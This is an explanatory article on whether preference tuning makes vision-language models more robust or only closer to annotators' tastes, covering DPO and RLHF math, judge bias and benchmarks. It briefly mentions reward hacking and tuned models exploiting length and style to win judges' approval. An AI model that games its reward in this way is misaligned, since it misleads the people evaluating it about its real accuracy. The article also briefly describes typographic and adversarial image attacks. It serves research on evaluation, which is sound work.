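# Does preference tuning make vision-language models more robust, or only closer to their annotators?

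## What is preference tuning, and what would robustness mean here?

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text together. People use VLMs to caption photographs, read scanned documents, answer questions about a scene or sort pictures into categories. Developers often follow the main training with a stage called preference tuning. Each training example has an image, a question and two answers, one of them marked as better, and training makes answers like the marked one more probable. Developers commonly report that the tuned model hallucinates less, meaning that it makes fewer statements the image does not support, and some also call it more robust.

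A robust model keeps giving correct answers when the pictures or questions differ from its training data or are designed to mislead it. Preference tuning targets this only indirectly, because it trains the model to give the kind of answers the annotator preferred, and the annotator may have rewarded accuracy, length, or a confident tone.

### Two kinds of vision-language model

Contrastive VLMs score how well an image and a text match. The best known is CLIP, introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) and trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. One encoder turns the image into a list of numbers (an embedding), and another does the same for the text. Training moves the embeddings of true pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart. To classify a photograph of a dog, a user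 supplies candidate captions such as "A photo of a dog." and "A photo of a cat.", and CLIP picks the caption whose embedding is closest to the image's. It does not generate text. CLIP reached 76.2% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, without using any of its 1.28 million training examples.

Generative VLMs write answers. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) describes LLaVA, which joins CLIP's image encoder to a language model through a matrix that converts image features into the kind of vector the language model uses for words. The language model then writes a reply piece by piece. In one of LLaVA's training examples, the image shows people loading luggage into a car in an underground garage, the question is what type of vehicle it is, and the answer is a black sport utility vehicle. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reproduce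 given answers like this one, without wrong answers to compare them with.

### From two answers to a tuned model

Sun, Shen and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Large Multimodal Models with Factually Augmented RLHF*, give an example that can illustrate the whole procedure. A photograph shows a parked motorcycle with nobody on it, and the question is what gender the person riding it is. One answer is that no one is riding the motorcycle. The other, which their model gave after SFT, is that the rider is a man. The image $I$, the question $x$, the chosen answer $y_w$ and the rejected answer $y_l$ (for "winner" and "loser") form one preference pair.

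The usual way to turn such choices into numbers is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It supposes that every answer has a hidden score, the reward $r$, and that the probability of preferring one answer to another depends on the two scores:

$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid I, x) = \frac{e^{r(I,x,y_w)}}{e^{r(I,x,y_w)} + e^{r(I,x,y_l)}} = \sigma\big(r(I,x,y_w) - r(I,x,y_l)\big)$$

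Here $\succ$ means "preferred to", and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If "no one is riding" scores 2 and "a man" scores 0.5, the model predicts that annotators choose "no one is riding" about 82% of the time. Adding ten to both scores wouldn't change this prediction, because it depends only on the difference between them. One answer can therefore be preferred just as easily when both are wrong as when one is right.

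Nobody can observe $r$, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) developers train a reward model $r_\phi$ to estimate it. They adjust its parameters $\phi$ to make this loss small:

$$\mathcal{L}_R(\phi) = -\mathbb{E}_{(I,x,y_w,y_l)\sim \mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(I,x,y_w) - r_\phi(I,x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over it. With the scores above, the motorcycle pair contributes a loss of 0.20. If the scores were swapped, so that the reward model gave the response with the imaginary man the higher score, the loss would rise to 1.70.

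The VLM itself then trains against the reward model:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(I,x)\sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,x)}\big[r_\phi(I,x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid I,x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid I,x)\big)\Big]$$

$\pi_\theta(y \mid I,x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, gives to answer $y$, and the dot stands for all possible answers. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, usually a frozen copy from the end of SFT. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the two models' answer probabilities differ, and $\beta$ sets how strongly training penalizes that difference. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) explains that the penalty keeps the model near the kind of answers on which the reward model is accurate.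 Without it, training tends towards reward hacking, in which answers get high scores from the reward model but people judge them no better.

That formula averages over the training images and questions, so the penalty directly discourages strange answers only on those inputs. A model whose answers changed little there may well have changed little on unfamiliar images too, but the objective does not enforce this.

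Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the RLHF problem for a given reward:

$$\pi_r(y \mid I,x) = \frac{1}{Z(I,x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid I,x)\,e^{r(I,x,y)/\beta}$$

$\pi_r$ is the best possible model for reward $r$, and $Z(I,x)$ is the sum over all possible answers that makes the probabilities add up to one. Computing $Z$ is hopeless in practice. But solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log Z$, and the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts two rewards for the same image and question, so $Z$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the VLM alone:

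$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(g_w - g_l)\big)\big], \quad \text{where } g_w = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid I,x)} \text{ and } g_l = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid I,x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid I,x)}$$

$g_w$ and $g_l$ measure, on a logarithmic scale, how far training has raised or lowered the probability of the chosen and the rejected answer. At the start the two models are identical, so both fractions equal 1 and every pair contributes $\log 2$, about 0.69, to the loss. Training lowers the loss by making "no one is riding" more probable than in the reference model, or "a man" less probable. *Aligning Visual Contrastive learning models via Preference Optimization* (Afzali, Khodabandeh and colleagues, 2024) draws on an earlier theorem to point out that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected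 answer faster than it raises that of the chosen one. A model could therefore learn to avoid "a man" without learning to recognize that the seat is empty.

The same paper applies DPO to CLIP, treating CLIP's matching scores over a fixed list of captions as the answer probabilities $\pi_\theta$. With the text encoder frozen, each update moves the image's embedding towards the chosen caption and away from the rejected one. Afzali and colleagues add a second drift penalty, computed on clean images, because their preference pairs are few and mostly adversarial. This partly closes the gap in coverage described above.

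### Who marks the better answer

Human annotators are the obvious source of preference data. Sun and colleagues collected 10,000 human comparisons for $3,000, and told crowdworkers to pick the answer with fewer hallucinations and to weigh helpfulness only in a tie. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, worried that people often cannot agree on an overall ranking of two long answers with different faults, so they had annotators rewrite the wrong passages in responses to 1,400 prompts instead. The chosen and rejected answers therefore differ only where the model erred. Nguyen, Wilson and Dalins (2025), in their survey *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization*, call human feedback the gold standard for matching human values, but list bias and disagreement among its drawbacks. Feedback that captures human values well may still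 be unreliable about what a picture shows.

A stronger model can label the answers for far less money. Li, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *VLFeedback*, had OpenAI's GPT-4V rate answers from a pool of twelve VLMs for helpfulness, faithfulness to the image and ethics. This produced 399,400 pairs at about $0.004 per instruction. On a sample of 200 comparisons, GPT-4V agreed with human annotators 76% of the time, as often as the humans agreed with each other. This is decent evidence that GPT-4V can replace the annotators, but not that either was right about the image. Scores for helpfulness and faithfulness had nearly the same distribution, which Li and colleagues read as a sign that an answer's apparent helpfulness influences the judgement of its accuracy. GPT-4V was itself in the pool and gave its own answers the highest average score. *VaPR* (2025), a later paper on building preference data,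 warns that model-written labels can introduce differences in style and length and pass on the judge's own hallucinations.

Developers can also build pairs from known answers. In *Aligning Modalities in Vision Large Language Models via Preference Fine-tuning*, Zhou, Cui and colleagues (2024) kept 17,000 existing answers as the chosen ones and asked GPT-4V to write rejected versions with plausible errors. One rejected version gives two men in a boat fishing poles that are not in the photograph. The chosen answers are not strictly ground truth, though, because they come from LLaVA's training data, which Liu and colleagues generated with a text-only GPT-4 that had captions and object coordinates but not the images. Afzali and colleagues have cleaner labels. For a picture of a dog with the word "cat" written across it, they choose "dog" and reject "cat".

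Recent training methods mix these sources. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), on a family of VLMs from Alibaba, describes using both rule-based checks and model judges that compare each answer with a reference. Its "preference alignment" goal combines helpfulness, factual accuracy and style.

The source of the preference pairs determines what an experiment can show. When the pairs come from correct labels, agreeing with the annotator means being right on the training data. A robustness gain from such pairs may be real, but it is weak evidence about learning from human preferences. When people or GPT-4V choose the preferred answer, that answer can be wrong, so a higher preference score doesn't show whether the model became more correct or only agrees more with its annotators.

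### What can change after training

Distribution shift is a systematic difference between a model's training data and the data it later processes. The term covers very different problems.

The mix of people or places may change between training and deployment. *TPO* (2026), which concerns text models, distinguishes a group-level shift, where the proportions of groups change, from a prompt-level shift, where the same group starts asking different things. A VLM would face a new subpopulation if its preference pairs showed European kitchens and its users then photographed kitchens in rural Kenya.

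The image may be damaged. Zhou and colleagues added noise to a picture of a knife and a plate and had the model complete the phrase "there are a knife and". At some noise levels "fork" became more probable than "plate", apparently because knives and forks often appear together in text. Or the image may be intact but odd, like the photograph of a man ironing clothes on the back of a car that Liu and colleagues used to test LLaVA.

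*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found CLIP more robust than standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, such as unusual photographs, but generally no more robust on the other kinds it tested. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), models trained with captions were no more robust than ordinary classifiers trained on the same images, and both were far less robust than the original CLIP. CLIP's robustness to natural shifts therefore seems to come from its training data rather than its use of language. Any robustness a VLM gains from preference tuning may also come from the data, since preference pairs often add new images and better answers along with the comparisons.

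Other inputs are designed to mislead the model. A typographic attack puts misleading words in the picture, like the word "cat" on the dog. For an adversarial image, an attacker computes a pixel change, often too small for a person to notice, that makes the model call the dog something else. A question with a false premise, like the one about the motorcycle's missing rider, misleads through its wording, and the picture can be ordinary.

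Whether any of these counts as a shift depends on what the model was trained on. Li and colleagues included instructions with misleading queries in their training set, so a model tuned on it has already seen false premises. Testing that model on more false premises measures the effect of this training at least as much as it measures robustness to new kinds of input.

### Two hypotheses

Yu and colleagues write the difference between a chosen and a rejected answer as a sum, $Y = Y_p + Y_s + Y_n$. $Y_p$ is the behaviour people truly prefer, such as being trustworthy and helpful. $Y_s$ is shallow bias that happens to go with the chosen answers, such as a fondness for certain words, and $Y_n$ is random variation in phrasing. This is a useful start, but the question here needs a slightly different division. An annotator may sincerely prefer a long, warm, confident answer, and that preference would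 fall under $Y_p$ whether or not the answer is correct.

So let $A_S(\pi)$ be the share of shifted inputs of kind $S$ that model $\pi$ answers correctly, judged against ground truth. The robustness hypothesis is that tuning raises it: $A_S(\pi_\theta) > A_S(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. It has to name $S$, because gains on noisy photographs promise nothing about typographic attacks. It also concerns accuracy on the shifted data itself. The generalization gap, which is performance on familiar data minus performance on shifted data, can shrink merely because the model got worse on familiar data. (A stricter version asks for effective robustness, accuracy beyond what the model's ordinary accuracy would predict.)

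The taste hypothesis is that when the tuned model and the reference model give equally correct answers, annotators pick the tuned model's answer more than half the time. If so, tuning has taught the model something annotators like other than correctness. Earlier papers give reasons to expect this. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*, report that models exploit length and style under both RLHF and DPO. Sun and colleagues saw RLHF make answers wordier, and noted that users may favour wordy answers even though these tend to contain more hallucinations. *Token-Level Inference-Time Alignment for Vision-Language Models* (2025) assumes that aligned VLMs tend to develop shallow heuristics.

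A model is "only closer to its annotators" if the taste hypothesis holds and the robustness hypothesis fails, but both can hold at once, sometimes within a single answer. When asked about the motorcycle after RLHF, the model of Sun and colleagues no longer described the rider as a man. Its answer correctly described the motorcycle as parked and did not guess the rider's gender, which is an improvement. But it also included several sentences about what the rider's gender might be and why one should avoid assumptions, and did not mention that there was no rider.

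## Which comparisons separate robustness from agreement with annotators?

After RLHF, the answer about the motorcycle was more accurate and wordier, and an annotator could have preferred it for either reason. To separate the two effects, a study needs a measurement that can change when only one of them does. The win rate, a common measurement, cannot do this. It is the share of comparisons in which a judge, either a person or another model, picks the tuned model's answer over a rival's.

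### Why a higher win rate is not enough

Suppose the judge's hidden score for an answer has two parts, $r = c + s$, where $c$ is credit for being correct and $s$ is credit for everything else, such as length, detail and tone. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the tuned model's chance of beating the base model:

$$p(\text{tuned wins}) = \sigma(\Delta c + \Delta s)$$

$\Delta$ is the tuned model's credit minus the base model's. When both answers are right, or both are equally wrong, $\Delta c = 0$ and the win rate depends only on style. A style advantage of 0.85 then gives the tuned model a 70% win rate.

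If the base model describes 50 of 100 unfamiliar photographs correctly, and the tuned model gets five of those 50 wrong and improves on none of the others, accuracy falls from 50% to 45%. Even if the judge catches all five mistakes, the tuned model still wins 70% of the other 95 comparisons, so its overall win rate on this shifted data is 66.5% even though it has become less robust.

Real judges miss many of the mistakes. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture of a park bench with a question about the park's name. One answer explains that the name isn't visible, and the other invents a name and places it on the bench. The judge model picked the invented name, although it correctly replied that nobody could tell from the image when asked the question directly. Zou and colleagues then sorted human-labeled benchmark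 pairs by whether the preferred answer was also the more informative one, which GPT-4o judged without seeing the image. As a judge, GPT-4o agreed with the humans on 85.3% of the pairs where the preferred answer was more informative, but on only 26.3% of the rest. Its overall agreement was still 66.5%, because only about a third of the pairs were in the second group.

For text-only models, *Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) found no correlation between judges' preferences and concrete measures of safety, world knowledge and instruction following.

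### Why higher accuracy on shifted data is not enough either

Scoring against ground truth removes the judge's preferences from the measurement, but it doesn't separate robustness from general ability, because better models tend to score higher on both standard and shifted tests. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. Among models without special robustness training, accuracy on the standard test predicted accuracy on a newly collected version of that test almost perfectly. Preference tuning that improves a VLM's general ability would therefore raise its accuracy under distribution shift too, much as a larger image encoder might. Users would welcome that, but it wouldn't show that tuning had improved robustness in particular.

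Two measures try to take ordinary accuracy into account. Let $A_0(\pi)$ be model $\pi$'s accuracy on ordinary test data and $A_S(\pi)$, as before, its accuracy on shifted data of kind $S$. The generalization gap is the drop between them:

$$G_S(\pi) = A_0(\pi) - A_S(\pi)$$

The gap's usefulness depends on the scores used to compute it. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, compute it mostly from a judge's win rates, so it measures how well a text model's appeal to the judge carries over to a new domain.

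Taori and colleagues introduced effective robustness, which compares a model with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

$$\rho_S(\pi) = A_S(\pi) - \beta_S\big(A_0(\pi)\big)$$

$\beta_S(x)$ is the shifted accuracy that standard models typically reach when their ordinary accuracy is $x$. Taori and colleagues estimate it by fitting a line to the ordinary and shifted accuracies of many standard models, after applying the logit transformation $\ln(x/(1-x))$, which stretches the scale near 0 and 100%.

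An invented example shows how these measures behave. A developer tunes one base model in two ways, by SFT on the chosen answers and by DPO on the full pairs. For simplicity, the trend across standard models is a straight line in percentage points, $\beta_S(x) = 0.8x - 6$.

| Invented model | Ordinary accuracy | Shifted accuracy | Generalization gap | Expected shifted accuracy | Effective robustness |
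|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 70 | 50 | 20 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| After SFT | 76 | 52 | 24 | 54.8 | −2.8 |
| After DPO | 78 | 53 | 25 | 56.4 | −3.4 |

Accuracy on shifted data rose by three points after DPO, but the gap between ordinary and shifted accuracy widened from 20 to 25 points. The DPO model is also 3.4 points less accurate on shifted data than a typical model with 78% ordinary accuracy. SFT alone produced two of the three points, so the rejected answers might explain the remaining one. SFT also produced most of the fall in effective robustness, so DPO is not the main cause of that fall.

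The gap can also widen when effective robustness rises and narrow when it falls, so a shrinking gap is poor evidence of robustness unless the accuracies are reported with it. On this trend line a typical model's gap is $0.2x + 6$, so it grows from 20 points at 70% ordinary accuracy to 21.6 at 78%. A model scoring 78% on ordinary data and 57% on shifted data would have a gap of 21 points, wider than the base model's, but an effective robustness of +0.6. A damaged model scoring 60% and 41% would have a narrower gap of 19 points, but an effective robustness of −1 and accuracy on shifted data nine points below the base model's.

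High effective robustness can also accompany lower accuracy on the shifted data. Taori and colleagues scored classifiers on the worst of several nearly identical video frames. Models trained to resist adversarial images averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness on one such test, but the ResNet-50 models among them were on average 8.5 points less accurate on it than ResNet-50 with ordinary training. Taori and colleagues therefore say a robustness method should raise both effective robustness and accuracy on the shifted data.

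Effective robustness depends heavily on which test counts as ordinary. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data* (2023), Shi, Carlini and colleagues compared models trained on ImageNet with models trained on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs. On the same shifted test, the YFCC models looked more robust when ImageNet was the ordinary test, but the ImageNet models looked more robust when held-out YFCC pictures were used instead. Shi and colleagues suggest predicting shifted accuracy from both ordinary tests together, which shrinks much of the apparent advantage of CLIP-like models.

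Preference tuning has this problem. If the preference pairs resemble the ordinary test images, tuning will raise ordinary accuracy more than shifted accuracy, and effective robustness will fall even though the model got no worse at anything. This could explain the −3.4 in the example. The trend line also requires dozens of comparable models, and a study with one base model and two tuned versions has only three. Such a study can still report both accuracies and compare DPO with SFT directly.

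### The controls a sound study needs

Every version should start from the same base model. Separately released VLMs differ in image encoder, language model and training data, and any of these could explain a difference in robustness.

One version should then receive SFT on the same images and chosen answers. It gets any benefit from the new images and better answers, so any remaining advantage of DPO must come from the rejected answers or the training objective. Song, Yun and colleagues (2026) ran this matched comparison in *RL makes MLLMs see better than SFT* and say that comparing DPO only with the untuned model is unfair. The two runs also need comparable stopping points. In *The Evolution of Out-of-Distribution Robustness Throughout Fine-Tuning*, Andreassen, Bahri and colleagues (2021) found that models pre-trained on larger datasets showed effective robustness during fine-tuning but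 lost it by the time training converged. A short DPO run might therefore look more robust than a long SFT run just because it stopped earlier.

The preference data should not include the shift being tested, so that training on that shift cannot explain a gain in robustness. Tests on one kind of shift also cannot replace tests on another. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes such as noise and blur predicted robustness to natural shifts weakly at best.

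Removing the images can show whether a model's gains come from the text alone. If the tuned model keeps its lead over the base model when researchers ask the shifted questions without images, it has probably learned to guess better from the wording. Researchers can also tune a second copy on the same preference pairs with the images taken out. If that copy improves just as much, the tuning improved its grasp of language or of what annotators like, not its ability to interpret images.

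Judge models also need to be tested without the image. When Zou and colleagues withheld it from six judges, agreement with human choices fell by less than 3 points on one benchmark and less than 5 on another. *A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) points out that in benchmarks of this kind, the answer that fits the image tends to be the better written of the two, so a judge can score well without using the image.

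Khanbayov and Kurban also warn about a subtler version of the test, in which researchers edit the picture so that the right verdict flips and then check whether the judge's verdict flips too. A judge may fail because it ignores the picture or because it misses the edit. On 22 science questions with unedited pictures, Llama 3.2 Vision always scored sound reasoning above a version with a planted visual error, so it was plainly using the picture. Yet the edits affected its verdicts no more than a harmless re-encoding of the image did, and researchers who ran only the edit test could have wrongly concluded that it ignored the picture. Researchers should therefore run the planted-error check alongside any edit test.

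Scoring answers against ground truth rules out the judge's taste, unless the scoring rule rewards the same taste in another form. Rao and Rachuri (2026), in *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?*, applied DPO to Janus-Pro-7B, a model that both interprets and generates images. For image understanding, a rule chose the preferred answer in each of the 1,300 pairs without human labels, picking the one that overlapped more with reference captions. The test score counted how many things from such captions an answer mentioned, so longer answers had more chances to score. Over three training runs, the score rose by 0.26 on a scale from 0 to 6, while answers grew by about nine words. Rao and Rachuri attribute 42% of the gain to the added length. The other 58% looks like better content, but even that part shows little about robustness because the training pairs and the test reward almost the same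 thing.

Comparing answers of the same length rules out gains that come only from writing more. In *BA-DPO* (2026), a text-only study, a judge ranked models tuned on human preferences in order of answer length, so quality could not be separated from wordiness. Statistical corrections for length help only partly. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that one text model's length-corrected win rate still moved between 23% and 29% when only the instructed answer length changed. Matching lengths directly is safer, but it doesn't control for answers that include more unsupported detail in the same number of words. When Zou and colleagues compared only answers of similar length, the gap in GPT-4o's agreement between the easy and hard pairs fell from 59 points to about 45.

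Repeating training with different random choices, or seeds, helps rule out luck. *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations* (2023) fine-tunes CLIP models five times to recognize whether two shapes match, changing only the order of the training examples. In the two setups that generalized best, most runs did well on all three unfamiliar test sets, but one or two did much worse on all three. In *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which adapts VLMs from a few examples, the spread between three seeds averaged 28% of the mean score. These are not preference-tuning experiments, but they suggest that a single run may be unreliable.

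The size of the test matters too. In the invented example, DPO beat SFT by one point on shifted data. If the test had 1,000 questions, and on 100 of them one model was right and the other wrong, the standard error of that difference would also be about one point. More training runs would not reduce this error, since they would all be tested on the same questions.

### When the judge shares the annotators' tastes

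The test is contaminated if the model that labeled the preference pairs also judges the tuned model. Tuning raises $\Delta s$ by that judge's standards, and the judge then gives the result higher scores. Testing on new photographs doesn't remove this contamination, because the tuned model's answers keep the same length, tone and formatting.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this effect for text-only models in *Preference Leakage*. They had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 answer the same 30,000 prompts, trained one copy of a small model on each set of answers, and let both teachers judge both students. On average, a student's win rate under its own teacher was 23.6% above the mean of its win rates under the two teachers. For example, a student that won 62% of comparisons under its own teacher and 38% under the other would show about this much bias. When the teachers only chose between existing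 answers and the students learned from those choices through DPO, the figure dropped to 5.2%. VLFeedback probably lies between these cases, since GPT-4V rated all the answers and wrote some of them.

A different model from the same family is also a biased judge. When GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged the students trained on answers, the bias was still 8.9%. The bias was smallest on questions with definite answers, such as mathematics. In a later run, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the bias from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, which suggests that style accounts for much of it.

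VLMs show a related bias towards their own writing. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had twelve models caption 4,500 photographs and score one another's captions. After adjusting for how leniently each model judged and how well it captioned, they found that all twelve favoured their own captions. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave full marks to one of its own captions, which described wood as beehives and included a beekeeper who wasn't there. Most of the other models scored that caption below their own averages. Models built on Qwen also tended to favour each other's captions.

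Koyama and colleagues reduced the bias by combining the scores of five judge models, with little change in agreement with human ratings. This works only when the models' biases differ, and Zou and colleagues found a strong bias towards informative answers in judge models from OpenAI, Google and Meta alike. Human evaluators can also share a bias with the original annotators. If they like long, confident answers as much as the annotators did, they will favour the tuned model on new photographs whether or not it describes the photographs correctly.

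## Which benchmarks measure robustness, and which measure taste?

Even with an unbiased judge, a benchmark may reward what annotators like. What it measures depends largely on whether the correct answer is set by a person's choice, another model's rating, or a label of what the picture shows. Two popular benchmarks, *VL-RewardBench* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2024) and *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025), test whether the tuned model picks the better of two ready-made answers and don't score its own answers.

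| What decides the score | Benchmark | Items | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | VL-RewardBench | 1,250 pairs of answers | Share of pairs judged correctly |
| People's choices and known answers | Multimodal RewardBench | 5,211 pairs of answers | Share of pairs judged correctly |
| People's choices | Arena votes | Users' own images and questions | Rating based on wins |
| A judge model | MMHal-Bench | 96 questions about photographs | GPT-4's rating from 0 to 6 |
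| Labels of the picture | Object HalBench | Requests for detailed descriptions | CHAIR |
| Labels of the picture | AMBER | Descriptions and yes/no questions | CHAIR, coverage, accuracy |
| Labels of the picture | POPE | Yes/no questions about objects | Accuracy, precision, recall, F1 |
| Labels, shifted images | ImageNet-A, -R and -C | Hard photographs, artistic renditions, damaged images | Accuracy |
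| Labels, shifted images | ObjectNet | Household objects at odd angles and in odd places | Accuracy |
| Labels, shifted images | BREEDS | Familiar categories, unfamiliar subtypes | Accuracy |
| Labels, misleading text | SCAM | Objects beside a sticker naming something else | Accuracy |
| Labels, paired images | NaturalBench | Groups of two images and two questions | Share of groups with all four answers right |
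| Labels, shifted images and questions | FRAMES-VQA | Ten existing question-answering datasets | Accuracy by distance from the training data |

### Choosing between two answers

To make VL-RewardBench hard, Li, Wei and colleagues had four small VLMs judge pairs of answers from existing preference datasets, and kept the 3,785 pairs that all four got wrong. They then discarded pairs with wrong or unclear labels, and pairs whose answers were both correct and differed only in style. That left 932 pairs, to which they added 318 pairs of answers to reasoning problems. The benchmark therefore measures taste less than its name suggests. About 60% of its pairs concern hallucinations, where the better answer is normally the one that fits the picture.

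Its scores can also mislead because many of the pairs come from VLFeedback, RLHF-V and RLAIF-V, which developers use for preference tuning. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (Li, Fan and colleagues, 2026) found that 326 of 1,247 pairs overlap with RLAIF-V's training data. Models tuned on that data judged about 80% of the overlapping pairs correctly, compared with 60% to 64% for other models, but did no better than the others on the rest.

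A high benchmark score also doesn't guarantee that a scorer is useful. Li, Fan and colleagues trained a small scorer on a model's own outputs, labelled by automatic checks, and used it to pick the best of 16 captions. This lowered the share of captions that mentioned an absent object by 5.1 points compared with the model's default captions. Yet the scorer got 61.5% on VL-RewardBench, below two earlier versions that had not reduced hallucination (66.9% and 68.2%).

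Multimodal RewardBench combines taste and correctness in its overall score but separates them by category. For open-ended questions, three annotators marked each answer as correct or incorrect and also chose the better one. Yasunaga and colleagues count a pair as pure preference only if both answers were right or both were wrong, which leaves 654 of the 5,211 pairs. Nearly all the others test correctness. Results from early 2025 suggest that a model can share people's tastes and still be a poor judge of pictures. The 11-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Vision agreed with people on 65.8% of the pure preference pairs, close to GPT-4o's 69.0%. On short questions about what a picture shows, it picked the correct answer only 55.8% of the time, compared with 87.2% for GPT-4o and 50% for guessing.

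Some categories also reward length by accident. In the pairs on social bias, the question may be whether the person pictured is rich or poor, and the preferred answer is that this is unclear. Li, Fan and colleagues trained two sizes of their scorer with the same recipe, but one got 99.8% on these pairs and the other got 18.7%. They attribute the difference to answer length, which raised one scorer's result and lowered the other's.

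Arena votes are the most direct measure of preference. On sites such as WildVision, visitors bring their own picture and question, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one. The site turns the votes into ratings, usually with a formula like Bradley-Terry. An advantage is that the inputs are more varied than in most benchmarks. But nobody checks the votes against the picture, so a higher rating, like any other win rate, could mean that the model is more accurate or only that voters prefer its style.

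Researchers do confuse robustness benchmarks with taste benchmarks. Song and colleagues, who ran the matched comparison of DPO and SFT, list VL-RewardBench among their robustness benchmarks while describing it as a measure of alignment with human preferences. It has no planned shift in the images or questions, and the model only judges answers that others wrote. Their 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 43.3% after SFT and 43.0% after DPO, and their 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 40.6% and 42.8%. The pairs were selected because small models misjudge them, so it is unsurprising that all four scores are worse than guessing. Song and colleagues write that DPO consistently beat SFT across the robustness benchmarks, but the smaller model scored lower after DPO on this one, although a difference of 0.3 points on 1,250 pairs is noise. The other two benchmarks in the group, NaturalBench and MME-RealWorld,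 score the model's own answers against labels, so the mistake weakens only part of their evidence.

### Counting hallucinations

Sun and colleagues created MMHal-Bench to test their RLHF model. A text-only GPT-4 compares each answer with a human-written reference and a list of what the image contains, then rates it from 0 to 6. An answer without hallucinations gets between 3 and 6, depending on how informative it is, so a model's average rating can rise without any reduction in hallucination. The share of answers rated below 3 is a better measure of hallucination. But because GPT-4 can't see the image, it may count a true detail as invented if the reference doesn't mention it.

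CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance) replaces the judge's opinion with object labels. It has two versions, one for mentions of objects and one for whole captions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{mentions of absent objects}}{\text{all mentions of objects}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{captions that mention an absent object}}{\text{all captions}}$$

Suppose one photograph shows a motorcycle, a car and a bench, and the model's caption mentions all three plus a person who isn't there. Its caption for a second photograph correctly mentions a dog and a frisbee. One of the six mentions is wrong, so $\text{CHAIR}_I$ is 17%, and one of the two captions contains an error, so $\text{CHAIR}_S$ is 50%. If tuning shortens the first caption to "a parked motorcycle", both scores fall to zero, even though the model now leaves out the car and the bench. Inventing a helmet wouldn't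 raise either score, because helmets aren't among the 80 object categories of COCO, the photograph collection that usually supplies the labels.

*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (2023) criticizes this kind of measurement as sensitive to the wording of the instruction and biased towards short captions, and *H-POPE* (2024) repeats the criticism. Object HalBench, which applies CHAIR to long descriptions, varies the wording of the request to reduce the sensitivity to wording. AMBER helps with the bias towards short captions by also reporting coverage, the share of labelled objects that the description mentions. In the example, coverage of the first photograph would fall from 100% to 33%.

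Even a real fall in CHAIR may have little to do with the preferences. Li, Fan and colleagues ran one round of DPO on captions the model had written itself. $\text{CHAIR}_S$ fell from 44.6% to 41.4% when they picked the chosen and rejected captions by checking them against the labels, and to 41.2% when the pairs were random. It fell to 39.0% with pairs picked by their scorer, so most of the improvement didn't require knowing which caption was better.

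*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* introduced POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), which uses questions such as "Is there a chair in the image?" instead of free descriptions. Half of the questions are about absent objects. *Nullu* (2024) describes a common setup with 500 COCO photographs and six questions about each. One version uses random absent objects, another uses common ones, and the "adversarial" version uses absent objects that often appear with those in the picture.

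Response length can't affect POPE's yes/no scores, but a general reluctance to say yes can. A model that says yes less often will invent fewer objects but miss more real ones. Precision, the share of its yes answers that are right, may then rise while recall, the share of present objects it finds, falls. In the larger of Song and colleagues' models, precision was 1.6 points higher after DPO than after SFT and recall was 1.0 point lower, so F1, which combines the two, barely differed. POPE is also a weak test of robustness to distribution shift, since many VLMs train on COCO photographs, which POPE uses.

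### Shifted and misleading inputs

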